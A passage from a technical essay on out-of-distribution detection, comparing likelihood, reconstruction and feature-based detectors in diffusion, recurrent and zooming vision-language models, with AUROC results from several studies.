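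*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists several proposed corrections, including typicality tests, comparing the likelihoods from two models, and correcting for how simple a picture is. None of these seems to have solved the problem. In the comparison of detectors in *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026), a typicality test had an average AUROC of 70% over 12 pairs of familiar and foreign collections, and did slightly worse than chance at separating CIFAR-10 photographs from faces.

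These results are compatible with the success with digits. Schott and colleagues started their search from random noise, which is more complicated than a digit, while the pictures that misled Glow were less varied than its training photographs. But the results count against the simplest version of the solution. A model can learn to estimate $p(x)$ and still rate nonsense as likely, because its estimate depends mostly on fine detail and colour, not on what the picture shows.

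### Diffusion models as classifiers and detectors

Generative models have improved enormously since Glow. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, can handle the photographs that defeated analysis by synthesis. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, turned several image generators into classifiers. With a diffusion model, this works as follows:

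1. Add random noise to the picture.
2. For each class, have the model remove the noise with a prompt such as "A bad photo of a dog".
3. Choose the class whose reconstruction is closest to the original, averaged over different amounts of noise.

One test used pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Of the answers from Google's Imagen that matched either the shape or the texture, 99% matched the shape, compared with an average of 96% for people and 21% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Imagen classified 71% of distorted or altered pictures correctly, but ViT-22B, the largest ordinary classifier in the comparison, reached 80%.

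Some of the preference for shape probably comes from the noise, which hides fine texture. When the researchers trained a ResNet-50 on noisy pictures, it chose the shape 57% of the time, and 78% when the test pictures were noisy too. This agrees with Wolff and colleagues' later finding that blurring alone makes a model's errors more human. So we can't be confident that Imagen makes human-like errors because it learned $p(x|y)$.

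This procedure always chooses a class, as in the two-class example. If the classes are the 1,000 in ImageNet, one of the prompts must give the closest reconstruction of the photosphere, even if all 1,000 reconstructions are poor. Jaini and colleagues tested which class the models chose but did not test whether they could reject a picture altogether. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) reports that later research on these classifiers has also focused more on accuracy than on systematic failures.

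They also need a lot of computation, because the model has to run several times for every class. *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) reports that they tend to do better on concepts that were common in training, so they may do worse on unusual scenes.

Javid and colleagues tested whether a diffusion model could reject a picture by its likelihood or by how badly the model reconstructs it. Likelihood had an average AUROC of 58%, not much better than chance, so better image generation has not fixed the problem that Glow had. Correcting for simplicity left the average at 58%. The best detector based on reconstruction averaged 82%, but it scored only 46% at telling CIFAR-10 pictures from the CIFAR-100 pictures it had trained on.

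Reconstruction can fail to single out foreign pictures even with a perfect model. Suppose all familiar pictures lie at either −1 or +1 on some scale, and a foreign picture lies at 0. If the noise is so heavy that it hides which side a picture came from, the model's best reconstruction is the average, 0. This matches the foreign picture exactly and is off by 1 for every familiar one.

In this example, the model's uncertainty about which side is correct is still useful. Javid and colleagues look for signs of such uncertainty in a middle layer of the network. They make small random changes to the noisy picture and measure how much the layer's output changes. Combining this measure with reconstruction error raised the average AUROC to 90%, though it was 100% for some pairs and only 54% for telling faces from CIFAR-100 pictures.

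Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a diffusion model on the features that a ResNet-18 classifier computes from pictures, rather than on the pixels. They point out that likelihood depends on how the data is represented. If a transformation stretches one region of the data to ten times its length, the density there falls to a tenth, so a point that looked likely can then look unlikely.

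For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the likelihood of the features separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 87%. In the comparison by Javid and colleagues, which used a different diffusion model, the AUROC for pixel likelihood on the same pair was 56%. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar collection, the AUROC was 73% for features and 48% for pixels.

That is a large improvement over pixels, but it only makes likelihood about as good as existing detectors. In the OpenOOD comparison, plain softmax confidence scored 88% on pictures close to CIFAR-10. Shao and colleagues had already found that a simple combination of bell curves detected a classifier's mistakes from its features better than more flexible generative models did. So the choice of features seems to matter more than the flexibility of the model that estimates their likelihood.

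The recent results therefore give more support to the view that networks hold a warning signal than to the original hypothesis about $p(x)$. The useful information was in a classifier's features or in the middle of a diffusion model, and the natural measure of a picture's likelihood mostly failed to capture it. Li and colleagues found that the features have limits too.

### Networks with return connections

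Kar and colleagues found that monkeys' brains take longer over difficult pictures. Spoerer and colleagues (2020) reported recurrent networks whose processing time tracks human reaction times, which supports the idea that people use recurrence to recognise objects. But a network can take longer over the same pictures that slow people down and still give a confident wrong answer.

Golan and colleagues tested two kinds of recurrent network on pictures that show nothing recognisable. One was a capsule network, whose layers repeatedly adjust which of their units pass signals to one another. The other was a predictive coding network, in which return connections carry predictions about what earlier layers should contain. Selective tuning also lets later layers affect earlier ones, but it uses its return pass differently.

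Images made to suit these networks had a little more structure than those made for feed-forward ones, but people still mostly couldn't recognise them. On digits, both networks matched people's ratings significantly less well than the best models did. On photographs, the predictive coding network ranked near the bottom.

The capsule network was among the weaker models when the researchers used its ordinary class outputs, but among the best when they classified digits by how well it could reconstruct the picture. The network was recurrent in both cases, so the improvement probably came from comparing the picture with a reconstruction. This counts against the claim that any return pass would prevent confident nonsense, though two networks are a small sample and neither traces a response back to its source as Tsotsos proposes.

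The two cures also overlap somewhat. Analysis by synthesis generates a digit, compares it with the picture and adjusts it, over and over. Schott and colleagues used this slow search because a feed-forward network that estimates the code in one pass, though quicker, would have been easy to fool. JEM-20 also refines its representation of each picture in 20 steps before classifying it. Some of the benefit of both methods may come from this repeated processing. That would give Tsotsos's view a little support, but these programs repeat their work on every picture, whether or not anything seems wrong.

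### Models that crop and zoom

Some reasoning VLMs of 2025 and 2026 can do something closer to a double take, cropping a picture and zooming in to inspect a detail again while they work out an answer. This should help when the first look missed something small, but higher accuracy wouldn't show that a model had become better at noticing its own confusion.

Suppose a VLM is asked 100 questions about pictures. Without zooming, it gets 70 right and 20 wrong, and abstains on the other 10. With zooming, it answers all 100 and gets 78 right and 22 wrong. Its accuracy rises by 8 points, but it makes two more confident errors. A useful test has to count wrong answers and abstentions separately, and compare the same model with and without zooming.

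To support Tsotsos's view, a model would also have to select misclassified images for a second look more often than correctly classified ones, and then either correct its answer or lower its confidence.

Kim and Moon's results give some reason for doubt, since the VLMs they tested were mostly poor at predicting which tasks would be hard for them. A model that used such predictions to decide when to zoom would often zoom when it didn't need to. The probabilities it gives its own answers might be a better basis for the decision, though still a weak one.

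A second look should work best when something obvious is missing. If nobody attached a picture, trying to crop it would fail, which could expose a mirage if the model tried it and didn't ignore the failure. The photosphere is a harder case, because zooming in only enlarges the same glowing texture.
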